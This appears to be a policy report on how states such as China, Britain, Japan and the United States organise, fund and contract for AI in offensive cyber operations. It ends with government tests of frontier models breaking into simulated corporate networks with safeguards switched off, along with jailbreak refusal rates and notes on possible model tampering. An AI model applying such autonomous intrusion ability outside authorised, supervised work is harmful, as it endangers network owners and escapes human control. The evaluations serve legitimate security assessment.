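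Procurement records are more direct evidence of the PLA's intentions. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees found a notice of 10 July specifying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for a military cyber range, a set of computer systems on which personnel practise. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice uses the military's own words and links AI to network attack more directly than any of the theoretical texts.

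A purchase notice records only what somebody wanted to buy. Cyber ranges also train defenders, who need a realistic attacker to practise against, so the notice's wording doesn't prove that the PLA was preparing an offensive unit. IANS reported that the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The committees also described several visits to the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, by people linked to one of the PLA's cyber intelligence units. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the company and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The House Homeland Security Committee lists an annex called "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", whose title suggests a firmer relationship than visits alone can establish.

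The leading Western assessment, Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, goes further than these texts. Remler describes intelligentized warfare as the central concept of China's military modernisation and expects Chinese AI to affect American security soonest through PLA cyber campaigns. For cyber operations, however, the report relies mainly on public tests of Chinese models and on a case in which a probably Chinese group used an American model. This evidence is about what Chinese hackers could do and does not show what the PLA has told its cyber units to do.

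Remler also argues that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of the state, because a 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work. The legal point is strong, but Remler accepts that practical problems slow military adoption, including old software, lack of trust and unclear accountability. American officials describe much the same problems. *Red Lines* urges governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. That is sensible advice for defending a network, but it does not establish how much the PLA uses these models.

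By the five criteria, China has a permanent cyber force with a high rank in the military. It has published no doctrine for AI in cyber operations and no equivalent of the 2018 American law on clandestine operations. The cyber range notice suggests that training with AI is at least planned. Remler is probably right that the PLA is heading towards AI-enabled cyber operations, but the Chinese texts alone can't show how far it has got.

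### Britain's National Cyber Force and its new command

Britain has explained its approach to offensive cyber operations in unusual detail. The National Cyber Force, set up in 2020, brings together the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, with staff from the foreign intelligence service and the defence science laboratory. In April 2023 the force published its operating principles in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*.

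The force promises that its operations will be accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountability comes through ministers, independent judicial oversight and a parliamentary committee. Precision means controlling an operation's timing and target, and calibration means assessing its likely impact, including the risk of escalation. These principles are too general to settle a hard case, but they give critics a standard for judging the force, and China's defence ministry has not provided one.

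The force also describes a "doctrine of cognitive effect", in which its operators try to change an opponent's behaviour by limiting the information available to the opponent or undermining confidence in it. Sometimes the opponent is not meant to realise that a cyber operation was the cause. British planners therefore also aim to influence what people think, as China does in the Japanese paper's account of intelligentized warfare, which focuses on the enemy's will, although the British do so on a smaller scale and with published limits.

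In June 2025 the British government published a Strategic Defence Review, written by a team from outside government, and accepted its recommendations. The review resulted in a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command, which leads the defence of military networks and covers electronic warfare, such as jamming the signals that guide drones. The command also coordinates offensive work with the National Cyber Force, which still carries out offensive cyber operations.

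The review gives AI a prominent place, but mostly outside cyber operations. It recommends AI and autonomous systems throughout the armed forces, and the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Commanders could in principle attack a target found this way with a cyber operation instead of a missile. Using an AI agent to break into a network is different, and neither the review nor the 2023 principles explain who would supervise such an agent.

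British officials are more open about the AI they expect from opponents. The National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive part of GCHQ, warned in its 2026 annual review that AI would probably enable a ransomware attack (one that locks a victim's data until someone pays) on critical infrastructure by 2028, and judged China best placed to launch AI-powered attacks on Britain. Guo and Li's *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, covered the warning and quoted Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who replied that Western countries were the ones turning advanced AI into a weapon. An expert with a stake in the dispute, quoted in a state newspaper, is weak evidence about Western programmes, but the exchange fits a familiar pattern in which each side describes the other's AI as offensive and its own as a response.

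Britain therefore meets the criteria of doctrine, permanent organisation and legal authority for cyber operations in general. Its published texts show that it intends to adopt AI for these operations, but they contain little about its use.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan took longer to permit operations in foreign networks, partly because its constitution protects the secrecy of communications and limits the use of force. In May 2025 its parliament passed legislation on "active cyber defence". The legislation allows the government to collect certain data on internet traffic that enters, leaves or passes through Japan, and to analyse technical details such as network addresses to find hostile servers. It does not allow the government to use the content of messages or collect purely domestic traffic.

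In Japan, once the authorities find a server used for a serious attack, the police can enter it and neutralise the threat. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to act against highly organised attacks from abroad. An independent commission must approve a measure first, except in emergencies. Japan calls these measures defence, but under the definition used here, disabling a foreign server is an offensive cyber operation even when it stops an attack.

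The law takes effect in stages. A new National Cybersecurity Office opened on 1 July 2025. The provisions on neutralising servers had to start within 18 months of the law's promulgation on 23 May 2025, which means by November 2026. Those on communications data must start by November 2027. Japan's standing authority is therefore very new, and it will be some time before anyone can judge how the forces use it.

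The law gives AI no special role. Japan's defence ministry named cyber security as one of seven priority areas in its July 2024 policy on AI. Defenders could use models to sort large volumes of traffic data. An AI agent that chose which foreign server to disable would be a harder case, because the commission would have to approve a decision that no person had yet made.

### France, Germany, Israel, Russia and NATO

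France published the public parts of its doctrine for offensive cyber operations in January 2019. The armed forces may use these operations to learn about an opponent's military abilities, to reduce or neutralise them, and to alter what the opponent perceives. The cyber command, created in 2017, is responsible for planning, and the president has final authority over the armed forces. France's 2019 plan for military AI listed cyber defence as a priority, but France has not published rules for using AI agents in offensive cyber operations.

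Germany has a large cyber organisation, the Cyber and Information Domain Service, which it established in 2017 and later raised to the level of the army, navy and air force. The service has a unit for operations in foreign networks. German governments have published much less doctrine than the French and said far less about when they would use this unit. Legal debates about parliamentary approval make public statements on the subject sensitive.

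Israel's signals intelligence organisation, Unit 8200, has a worldwide reputation for cyber operations, and its veterans have founded many security companies. Yet the Israeli military has published no doctrine for offensive cyber operations comparable to the British or French texts. Ranking states by published doctrine alone would therefore place Israel below several countries whose forces are almost certainly weaker.

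Russia's official texts use different terms, "information security" and "information space", which cover both computer networks and the messages that people read. The defence ministry's 2011 paper on the information space focuses on defence and international law. In 2017 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, told parliament that Russia had created information operations troops, but officials did not publish a doctrine for them. Neither the 2011 paper nor Russia's national AI strategy, updated in 2024, explains how the country's hackers should use AI models.

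NATO has a published doctrine for cyberspace operations and treats cyberspace as an area of military activity like land, sea and air. It has no offensive cyber force of its own and leaves offence to its members, who can volunteer their national abilities for an allied operation while keeping control of the tools. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*, reported that alliance defenders were using AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, which is defensive work that NATO's mandate allows.

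### The states compared

The table compares public statements, so a blank or modest entry does not mean a weak force.

| State or alliance | Published doctrine for cyber operations | Dedicated force | Stated AI role in cyber operations | Stated offensive role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, with classified parts | Cyber Command | Broad; most public detail concerns defensive agents | Open and prominent |
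| China | Textbooks and white papers; binding guidance is secret | Cyberspace Force | Little in doctrine; one purchase notice mentions "intelligent attack" | Officials describe only defence |
| Britain | Yes, principles from 2023 | National Cyber Force; Cyber and Electromagnetic Command | General adoption; no published rules for offensive agents | Open, with stated limits |
| Japan | Law of 2025 | Police and Self-Defense Forces units | Cyber security is a priority for military AI | Neutralising servers used in attacks |
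| France | Yes, public parts from 2019 | Cyber command | Cyber defence is a priority for military AI | Open |
| Germany | Little on offence | Cyber and Information Domain Service | Little published | Acknowledged, with few details |
| Israel | None comparable | Unit 8200 and military cyber defence units | Little published | Rarely acknowledged |
| Russia | Information security texts, mostly defensive | Information operations troops | Little published | Officials describe mainly defence |
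| NATO | Yes | No offensive force of its own | Finding weaknesses in its own systems | Left to volunteering members |

Most of the fuller rows belong to democracies because their governments have to explain themselves to parliaments, courts and voters. Britain published its principles partly to show that its operations were lawful. China and Russia face less of this pressure, and Israel has chosen secrecy despite being a democracy. A state's silence is therefore a poor guide to its ability; if anything, a government with an advanced offensive programme has good reason to describe it vaguely.

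The documents also differ in age and purpose. France's doctrine was written before large language models were in general use, while the Chinese purchase notice is from July 2026. Japan's law sets out what the authorities are allowed to do, and *Science of Military Strategy* shows what Chinese officers study.

### Rival AI development as a target, and AI laboratories as assets

None of the Chinese, British, Japanese or allied texts described here names a rival's AI development as a target for disruption. Japan's law would leave the least room for such an operation. The authorities can act against a server because someone is using it in an attack, so a foreign laboratory's training cluster would not qualify merely because its owner was close to an important advance. British and French doctrine is looser. One of the National Cyber Force's stated methods is undermining an opponent's confidence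 in its own technology, and secretly degrading a model would have that effect. This is an inference from general wording, and nothing in the principles indicates that they were written with AI laboratories in mind.

Espionage is a more immediate concern than sabotage in American statements about China. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told a hearing that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, 2026). He was reasoning about what a sensible spy service would want, not quoting a Chinese plan. His concern was theft, and no Chinese text cited here proposes moving from theft to sabotage.

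Governments have been slow to name AI laboratories as assets to defend. The White House strategy of March 2026 comes closest, with its promise to protect the data, models and data centres behind American AI. Britain classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which entitles them to government help in an emergency. This covers data centres where a developer might train a model as well as those that store bank records and personal photos, but it does not single out AI developers.

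Japan's law concentrates on 15 sectors of essential infrastructure, such as electricity, finance and telecommunications, and AI development is not one of them. China's 2021 rules on critical information infrastructure list similar sectors but also cover other systems whose failure could seriously harm national security. Chinese officials could apply that clause to a leading AI laboratory without changing the rules or announcing it. A foreign planner therefore could not tell from the published text whether Beijing would treat damage to a training run as an attack on a company or on the state.

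## What budgets and contracts show

Budgets are a useful check on speeches and strategies because funding a priority, unlike announcing one, means taking money from something else. But they are easy to misread. The best-known figure on this subject is Cyber Command's request for 27.6 times as much AI funding as it had requested a year earlier. The figure is correct, but it leaves out a larger sum that Congress had already given the command outside the annual budget.

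### How a request becomes money

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. In the months before a fiscal year starts, the president sends Congress a budget request, and the Pentagon publishes "justification books" that explain it line by line. The armed services committees write an authorisation act, which approves programmes and sets policy but supplies no money. The appropriations committees write a separate act, which lets the Pentagon commit money. Officials then obligate that money, usually by signing a contract, and the Treasury pays as the contractor delivers.

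Congress often fails to pass appropriations by 1 October. It then normally passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at about the previous year's rate and usually forbids them to start new programmes.

Congress can also provide defence money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. This money is a one-time addition to the annual budget, and the Pentagon may have several years to commit it.

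### A rise from $5 million to $138 million

Cyber Command's research and development budget includes a line called "AI for Cyber Operations". The command requested $5 million for it in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, and plans smaller sums after that, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, gives the same figures for both years, taken from the budget justification book.

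| Fiscal year | Status | Amount | Multiple of the 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Requested | $5 million | 1 |
| 2027 | Requested | $138 million | 27.6 |
| 2028 | Planned | $124 million | 24.8 |
| 2029 | Planned | $50 million | 10 |
| 2030 | Planned | $47 million | 9.4 |

Perez, a reporter at the technology news site MeriTalk, found that the command had moved the first $5 million from its existing operations and maintenance budget to set up the programme. The Cyber National Mission Force was to use the money for 90-day trials of commercial AI, each aimed at a particular operational problem. The command also planned common standards for labelling its data so that AI tools could use it.

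Planned funding falls after 2028, even though officials call the technology central. The most likely reason is that the early funding covers setup. Once the tools are in routine use, their licences and computing could become running costs, and the command could move them back to the operations budget, which supplied the first $5 million. This budget line would then shrink even as the use of AI grew. The figures for later years are also only planning estimates, which the Pentagon revises annually. But planners may have underestimated running costs, which is a real danger when suppliers charge for every use of a model.

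### What the money is for

Cyber Command divides its AI work into four purposes. One is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, where it wants AI to process large datasets faster and track what adversaries are doing, for both attack and defence.

The offensive purpose covers "AI enabled target development, automated planning, and mission dependency analysis". Target development means choosing which systems to disrupt. Automated planning would draft the sequence of an operation. Dependency analysis would identify which military functions rely on which systems, for example whether an air defence unit depends on a particular data link. The command wants to shorten the targeting cycle and give commanders more options.

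These tasks belong mostly to the early stages of an operation. Breaking Defense's description of the offensive purpose does not mention gaining access to foreign networks, which is usually the slower part. But Perez found "vulnerabilities and exploits" among the command's areas of focus for AI, so the command is probably paying for that work too, perhaps from another budget line.

On defence, the command wants to analyse malicious code faster. Its teams collect this code on "hunt forward" missions, in which allies invite them to search allied networks for intruders. The command also wants to automate some intelligence work and standardise its reports.

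The fourth purpose is the shared foundation, which includes testing whether models behave as intended, training models and staff, and deploying generative AI and agents in operational environments. In 2027 the command also wants to set up AI task forces throughout its organisation and give staff access to large language models at several classification levels.

None of the four purposes mentions disrupting another country's AI development. The justification book describes China as investing heavily in AI and putting American infrastructure at risk, but cites this as a reason to improve American tools.

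### A small share of a growing cyber budget

The Department of War requests $20.5 billion for all cyberspace activities in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The AI line is about 0.7 per cent of that. The request for 2026 was $15.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025).

| Part of the cyber budget | 2026 request | 2027 request | Change |
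|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $9.1 billion | $12.1 billion | +33% |
| Cyberspace operations | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion | +43% |
| Cyber Command's share of operations | $2.6 billion | $4.1 billion | +58% |
| Research and development | $0.61 billion | $0.63 billion | +3% |
| Total | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion | +36% |

Cyber Command's share grew fastest, by $1.5 billion. The AI line accounts for only $133 million of that growth, or about 9 per cent, so most of the extra money is for things other than AI.

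AI may be important to operations even if it takes up a small share of the budget, because people, buildings and networks cost a lot, while one model licence may serve a whole force.

The budget's category names don't reliably show what the money is spent on. Perez put Cyber Command's research and development request for 2026 at $1.3 billion, more than twice the $612 million that the Congressional Research Service gives for cyber research and development across the entire Pentagon. The Pentagon must therefore be counting much of the command's research under "operations". It probably counts the AI line there too, since that line grew by far more than the research category did.

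### The $250 million that came first

Congress gave the Pentagon $250 million "for the expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort" in section 20005 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reconciliation act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The money remains available until 30 September 2029 (*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). The word "expansion" implies that the command was already doing AI work.

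The initial $5 million was the first line for AI in the command's annual budget, and it came with a one-time sum of $250 million. The growth rate depends on how that sum is spread across years. If the command spread it evenly over fiscal 2026 to 2029, it would have $67.5 million for AI in 2026 and $200.5 million in 2027, a threefold rise. But the Pentagon's plan for the act as a whole assigned $151.5 billion of $153.3 billion to fiscal 2026. If the AI money followed that pattern, the command had $255 million in 2026, and its request for 2027 is a cut of almost half.

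Actual spending has probably been slower than that. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that "a mere 50 percent" of the act's defence money had been obligated almost a year after passage. This is an average, so Cyber Command may have moved faster or slower, but it makes a smooth rise more plausible than either a 27.6-fold jump or a sudden cut.

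The one-time money expires at the end of fiscal 2029, so in 2030 the command would have only the planned $47 million for AI, unless it drew on other funds.

Congress put a larger sum in the same act for offensive cyber operations by Indo-Pacific Command, the US military headquarters for a region that includes China. CyberScoop (2025) reported that it was $1 billion, the act's largest cyber item. Defense One's *Pentagon gets millions for cyber in GOP reconciliation act* (2025) gives the figure as $1 million, almost certainly an error, since the act gives Cyber Command $250 million for AI.

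The $1 billion in the One Big Beautiful Bill is nearly a fifth of the 2026 request for cyberspace operations. The bill does not specify which operations or tools the money is for, according to TechRadar's *Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" set to award $1 billion funding*. The Pentagon could spend some of it on AI, or none. It could use the money to prepare operations against Chinese data centres, though nothing public indicates that it has, or against ordinary military targets such as command networks and air defences.

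### What Congress has enacted for 2027

As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year defence appropriation for fiscal 2027, so the $138 million was still a request. The Pentagon was running on a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December. On 8 December, House appropriators introduced an extension to 19 March 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). For most programmes, the text would only change the expiry date (House of Representatives, 2026, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*).

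The same measure includes full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore have a full year's funding for construction while its cyber operations still relied on stopgap funding.

A stopgap budget would hold back a line that is supposed to grow so quickly. If Congress gave the line the $5 million requested for 2026, and the stopgap limited spending to that year's rate, as is usual, the command could commit about $2.3 million from it by 19 March, compared with $64 million under the requested increase. Setting up AI task forces in new units might also count as a new start and have to wait.

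The reconciliation money reduces the effect of a stopgap, because Congress has already appropriated it and the command can keep committing it. This counts slightly against the Senate Appropriations Committee's argument that one-time money is a poor way to pay for defence. The committee was concerned about weapons whose makers need steady orders before they build a factory. One-time money is better suited to 90-day AI pilot projects, but not to the staff and computing needed to keep a successful pilot running.

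The final figure could still differ from the request. By August, three of the four House and Senate defence committees had marked up the spending plan, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would turn nearly $69 billion of requested one-time spending into annual funding, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The House also had the text of an authorisation bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December, but an authorisation would not provide any money for the AI line.

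### What the AI line leaves out

The $138 million is probably a minimum. Budget totals for cyberspace include classified programmes, but the Pentagon has traditionally sent their details to Congress in a secret annex, according to the Congressional Research Service. GovWin's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights*, from a firm that analyses government markets, puts 22 per cent of the Pentagon's 2026 information technology budget under "Classified Cyber". The Congressional Research Service's figures imply that all cyberspace activities made up about 23 per cent in 2025. Since the two shares are so close, the classified category seems to cover nearly the whole cyber budget, with only the totals and some individual lines made public.

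Intelligence spending is another gap in the public record. The government publishes little more than totals for the intelligence budgets, which provide most of the NSA's money. The NSA also gets part of the $3.6 billion for cyberspace operations that does not go to Cyber Command. The same officer runs the NSA and Cyber Command, and the two share people and facilities, so an AI tool that the NSA buys could support a military operation without appearing in Cyber Command's accounts.

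The Pentagon also buys AI under headings that do not mention it. HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, an entry in a commercial database of budget lines, describes a $903 million Cyber Command programme in 2026 for cyber weapons, tools and infrastructure. The Air Force had a separate line of $31.2 million for developing offensive cyber tools, according to HigherGov's *Distributed Cyber Warfare Operations*. Developers of such tools now routinely use AI, and an accountant would have no reason to record it separately.

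The headings that do mention AI are much bigger than Cyber Command's. The Department of War wants $58.5 billion for AI and for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. This includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" of very large-scale computing infrastructure and $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing systems and workflows. Cyber operators might use some of that computing. However, the department listed the $46 billion as mandatory funding, which depends on a new reconciliation act that Congress has not passed. Adding the $58.5 billion to the $20.5 billion for cyber would therefore combine money with different purposes and different degrees of certainty, and might count some programmes twice.

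Current and former officials told Matishak that they could not say where Cyber Command's AI effort was centred. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," one official said. Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green, who became the command's chief AI officer in September, may first have to count the projects.

### Allied figures, and why China has no comparable one

Konkel and DiMolfetta reported in December 2026 that NATO's spending on cyber defence had risen tenfold. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that annual spending had grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because of threats from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran (*НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз*, 2026). Its source was Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation.

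Such round figures could mean a rise from $20 million to $200 million or from $90 million to $900 million. Even $900 million would be less than 5 per cent of the Pentagon's cyber request. The sum presumably covers the alliance's own networks, not its members' national forces, which do all the offensive work. It also does not separate AI from other defences.

National totals are larger but no easier to interpret. The Record reported that NATO members have agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence within a decade, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for indirect spending such as cybersecurity. In its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), NATO expected 17 allies to meet the 1.5 per cent guideline that year. That category also includes energy supplies and transport links, so a country could meet the guideline by spending on infrastructure such as bridges. France's military spending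 law for 2024 to 2030 set aside about €4 billion for cyber, or roughly €570 million a year. Britain announced more than £1 billion in 2025 for its digital targeting web, which uses AI but mostly serves conventional weapons. Neither sum is comparable to Cyber Command's budget line for AI.

There is no comparable figure for China. The government announces a total defence budget each year but publishes no budget for the Cyberspace Force and nothing like a justification book. Some of the relevant spending also falls outside the defence budget, because the Ministry of State Security, universities and private contractors take part in Chinese cyber operations. Converting Chinese spending into dollars is also misleading, because salaries are lower in China.

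The Chinese military could adopt AI widely in its cyber forces without a large entry in any budget, so even a full set of Chinese accounts might not show it. The purchase notice of July 2026 asked for models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights for anyone to download. A military that uses such a model pays for chips, electricity and staff, but not for the model.

### Contracts for AI cyber tools

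Contracts are stronger evidence than budget requests because they show what a government has agreed to buy. But the value that newspapers report is often a ceiling, and the government may spend much less.

Forbes reported in November 2025 that Twenty, a start-up in Arlington, Virginia, had signed a contract with Cyber Command that summer worth up to $12.6 million. Twenty builds offensive tools and advertises automated operations against hundreds of targets at once, though its advertising does not prove that the tools work. The contract predated Cyber Command's AI budget line, and its ceiling was two and a half times the $5 million that the command requested for that line in 2026. The command was evidently already paying for offensive AI from other funds.

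The administration has moved to let vetted firms act against foreign criminal groups, so some companies may soon do more than supply tools. Some senators had reservations about intelligence agencies' involvement in such work, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, would limit the agencies' support for offensive cyber operations by non-government bodies.

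The Army has been more open about what it wants for defence. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Project Griffin, a pilot programme to buy agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders. The solicitation requires a record of every action, a way to reverse an agent's commands and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds. Administrators must also be able to set the confidence level the system has to reach before it responds.

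These terms are sensible and more precise than anything officials have said in speeches about human control. They also allow for less human control later. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator or "perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer until September, had been firmer in April, telling Axios that the command would never release a tool without a human in the loop. The two positions are compatible for now, because Pugh was talking about defending the Army's own networks and Novotny about a command that also attacks foreign ones.

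Price worries the Army almost as much as safety does. Suppliers often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so the bill rises with the amount of work. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies not to offer an impressive pilot and then an "inflated cost at the end". An enemy could raise the bill further by flooding a network with false alarms that an AI agent would have to read. With a fixed budget, the Army would then have to choose between overspending and ignoring some alerts.

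### Government access to commercial models

Building a leading AI model would cost more than Cyber Command's entire AI budget line for 2027, so the command has to use models that private companies make mainly for other customers.

The Pentagon began buying access on a large scale in mid-2025, when it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each ceiling is higher than Cyber Command's AI budget request for 2027. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first to get its models onto classified systems, followed by OpenAI, and that Google later signed its own deal.

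Money alone could not buy access to the models with the strongest hacking skills. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because of what it could do, and chose who could use it. In April the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access, but CISA, the agency responsible for cyber defence, did not, and the White House was still negotiating. Anthropic's decision thus put some parts of the US government ahead of CISA for a time. OpenAI was meanwhile offering governments a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

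Novotny's answer was to avoid relying on any single supplier. Cyber Command was building systems that let operators switch between models, including an "open-source made-in-China model." Switching protects the command if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws. It helps less when one company's model is clearly better than the rest, because the command would have to switch to a worse one. A Chinese model would also carry the risk of tampering that Sutton raised with Congress that month, and operators might not be able to detect the tampering.

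Like the Pentagon, NATO is turning to private AI companies. OpenAI announced in November that it would work with the alliance to find software weaknesses and speed up the response to attacks, InternetUA reported. That month NATO acknowledged that its ability to communicate and move forces increasingly depends on commercial digital systems outside military control, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026).

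### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest evidence of dependence is a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude the company from defence work. Congress created these powers mainly to keep out equipment that a foreign adversary might have sabotaged, so their use against an American AI developer was striking.

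The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

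In April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had access to Anthropic's most capable hacking model while the Pentagon was in open dispute with the company. There may be a legal explanation, such as an exception for testing. But an organisation that could easily replace a supplier would have little reason to keep using its product during such a dispute.

Cyber Command itself seemed less exposed. Novotny said in April that its operators were "very well set for what they need right now". Novotny knew what tools they had, so the statement deserves some weight, but a chief AI officer was unlikely to tell a reporter that the command had lost its best model.

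The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The concern is reasonable, because a company that can change how a model behaves, or refuse certain requests, could affect a military operation that depends on it. But the same is true of any developer that keeps control of its model, including OpenAI and Google. If the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with one of them, it would still have to trust the new developer.

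The military could reduce the problem by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, where the developer can't alter it. It would have to test each new version before installing it, and its operators would have older models than commercial customers while they waited. The Pentagon would still be relying on a private company to have kept its training data and computers secure.

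## What controlled tests of AI hacking ability show

Because the Pentagon relies on commercial models, tests of those models are good evidence of what a military could get from AI. In a controlled test, evaluators give a model a task on computers they own or simulate, and count how often it succeeds. In November 2026, an OpenAI model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to break into the hardest simulated network that British government testers had built. No model had finished a much easier network until April of that year. How much of this ability would carry over to a military operation depends largely on things the tests leave out.

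### Known flaws, puzzles and simulated networks

In the simplest tests, evaluators give a model software with a known flaw and check whether it can find or exploit the flaw. The answers are easy to mark, but the tests soon go out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark called ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on a version with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the new ones may be harder. In either case, the lower score is the better guide to the model's performance on current software.

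In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model must solve a security problem to reach hidden text, the "flag". Much of the best public evidence on such puzzles comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. Its hardest puzzles are for people with ten or more years' experience. No model could complete one before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. In May 2026 the same model scored 68.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Since one model's score can move by four points in a month, a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

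A puzzle tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. Evaluators therefore build cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Ranges also test whether a model can keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. When a model gets stuck, however, evaluators can't always tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

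### Zero Energy

AISI planted a weak route for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, which it spent five months designing, building and securing. The range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer's corporate network more than a power station's. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

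The table sets the results, from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), beside those that AISI reported in May.

| Reported | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
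| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on this network, which implies, at 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent there. The figure doesn't extend to other networks.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A fair comparison with humans would need human attackers on the same network. Some press coverage instead compared the fastest run with the five months AISI spent building the range, which is a different task from attacking it.

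AISI was most struck by the models' methods. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's safety framework. A model can reach that tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion.

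AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A military with special access, or with its own model, might not face those refusals. AISI has not yet run Anthropic's or Google's models on Zero Energy, so the result on that test doesn't show how the companies rank.

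### Tests on real software

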